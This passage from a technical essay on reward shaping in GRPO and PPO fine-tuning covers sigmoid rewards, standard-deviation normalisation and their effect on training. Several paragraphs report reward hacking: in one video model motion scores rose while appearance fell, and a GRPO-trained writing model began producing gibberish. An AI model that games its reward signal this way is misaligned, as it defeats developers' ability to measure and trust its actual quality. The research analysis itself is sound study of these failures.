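Raw logits also caused a problem, because they keep rewarding higher scores even when the scores are already high. Clipping an advantage limits a single update but doesn't make high scores worth less, because the batch average rises along with the scores. In a run with one of the two motion rewards and no further safeguards, the motion score on the VBench benchmark rose from 85.9 for the original model to 91.0, while the appearance score fell from 83.7 to 81.6, which Ye and colleagues call reward hacking. The full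 system also retrains the discriminators on new samples, adds the second motion reward and matches the noise levels of the two training terms. It scored 87.0 for motion and 83.6 for appearance.

### What normalisation restores

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards, which largely reverses the shrinkage. The table shows sigmoid rewards for three groups of centred scores. In the last column, the divisor is always 0.19, the standard deviation of the first group's rewards.

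| Centred scores | Mean subtracted | Divided by the group's own standard deviation | Divided by a fixed 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1 | −0.23, 0, 0.23 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 5, 6, 7 | −0.0033, 0.0009, 0.0024 | −1.37, 0.36, 1.00 | −0.018, 0.005, 0.013 |
| −7, −6, −5 | −0.0024, −0.0009, 0.0033 | −1.00, −0.36, 1.37 | −0.013, −0.005, 0.018 |

With the group's own standard deviation, all three groups have about equal influence on the policy. This solves the sigmoid's problem with very bad responses, but it also undoes much of the diminishing return at the top. A prompt on which every response already beats the reference more than 99% of the time now counts as much as one on which the policy is only breaking even. Some of the curve's effect survives within the group. Going from 5 to 6 raises the advantage by 1.73 and going from 6 to 7 raises it by 0.64, whereas with raw scores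 both steps would be worth 1.22. (Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so very small differences do eventually fade.)

In the standard form of GRPO, normalisation also weakens the KL penalty relative to the rewards. The penalty is a separate term in the loss, so dividing the rewards by the second group's standard deviation, 0.0024, increases their weight relative to the penalty by a factor of about 400. In the PPO runs of Fu and colleagues, the KL penalty was part of the reward, so any later rescaling of the advantages affected both equally.

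This difference may help explain why the sigmoid helped so little in their GRPO runs. They trained Gemma2-2B on UltraFeedback with five responses per prompt. Raw, standardised and min-max scaled scores produced similar training curves, as expected, because linear rescaling doesn't affect GRPO's advantages. The sigmoid did slightly better late in training. Even raw scores didn't lead to reward hacking. The win rate fell slightly towards the end, but so did the reward model's score.

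Fu and colleagues think GRPO was stable because it has no critic for large rewards to disrupt. Its normalisation may also have helped, because in a group of five no advantage can exceed 2, however extreme the raw score. GRPO thus provides some of the protection against outliers that a bounded reward gives PPO. But it doesn't prevent hacking in general. The writing model that Jia and colleagues trained with GRPO on ordinary reward scores began to produce gibberish.

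Restoring small differences is useful only if they reflect real differences in quality. In the stage of Rufus-Air that taught the model to search the web, Chang and colleagues used a language model to grade answers from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The same answer didn't always get the same grade. With 16 attempts per question, if one attempt scores higher than 15 others that tie, normalisation gives it an advantage of 3.75, whether it beat them by a full point or by 0.1, which might only be grading noise.

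Chang and colleagues therefore compared two runs that differed only in whether they divided by the standard deviation. The run without the division scored between 55.8 and 64.8 on held-out questions during training, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 for the run with it, and was ahead at every matched evaluation. With only one pair of runs and 200 validation questions, the six-point gap is suggestive but not conclusive. Still, the same problem should arise with saturated sigmoid rewards, because dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn an unreliable difference, such as a score of 6 versus a score of 7, into a full-sized update.

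The final stage of Rufus-Air was a GRPO run on raw scores. During it, the win rate on creative-writing prompts rose from 38.6% to 53.0%, and the other benchmarks monitored during the stage moved by at most 1.3 points. Chang and colleagues put this stage last to limit how long the policy trained on a reward it could exploit, and they released the checkpoint from iteration 29. So raw scores can work well in a short run, though there was no sigmoid run for comparison.

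Weng and colleagues wanted to keep both the group comparison and the diminishing return. Their version of GRPO divides by a fixed number, which they measure in a trial batch at the start of each training stage. A group's influence therefore fades as the group moves past the target, as the last column of the table shows. They measure the number again when they raise the target for the next stage.

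### Whether the flatness is a fault

Supporters of these transforms can reply that they want a weak signal at high scores, since reward hacking tends to start there. The per-prompt limit on gradients also helps, because when saturated prompts contribute little to a batch, more of the update goes to prompts on which the policy still does badly. This is consistent with the lower underfitting that Wang and colleagues saw with the log-sigmoid.

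A strong signal is also less useful when the reward model is inaccurate. Razin and colleagues (2025) tested a public reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, that separated responses more widely than three others for every starting policy they tried. Policies trained on it raised its score the most, but the true reward didn't rise to match because the model was inaccurate.

In the squeezed version of the true reward, by contrast, the small differences were all correct, and compressing them only slowed training. The harm from flatness at the top therefore depends on whether the reward model still ranks those responses correctly, which a developer can check. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with a centred score of 7 should beat one with a score of 5 about 88% of the time. If an independent judge prefers the higher-scored response in only about half of such pairs, the curve is discarding noise. If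 the judge prefers it in nearly 88% of them, the curve is discarding useful information, and a higher reference would recover some of it.

This defence covers only high scores. It doesn't justify a flat sigmoid when responses are terrible, and it doesn't help if a badly placed reference makes mediocre responses look excellent. The most likely explanation in SHIFT is that all the generated videos were on the low side of the curve, where the discriminator's preferences could still have been informative.

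The defence also depends on small differences in reward leading to small updates, which isn't the case in standard GRPO. Dropping the division by the standard deviation or using a fixed divisor would fix this. A developer could also leave out saturated prompts. Chang and colleagues did something similar when they trained Rufus-Air on reasoning problems, keeping only groups with an average reward above 0 and no higher than 0.8. With GRPO and a sigmoid, a similar ceiling would stop training on a prompt once the policy's responses beat the reference often enough.
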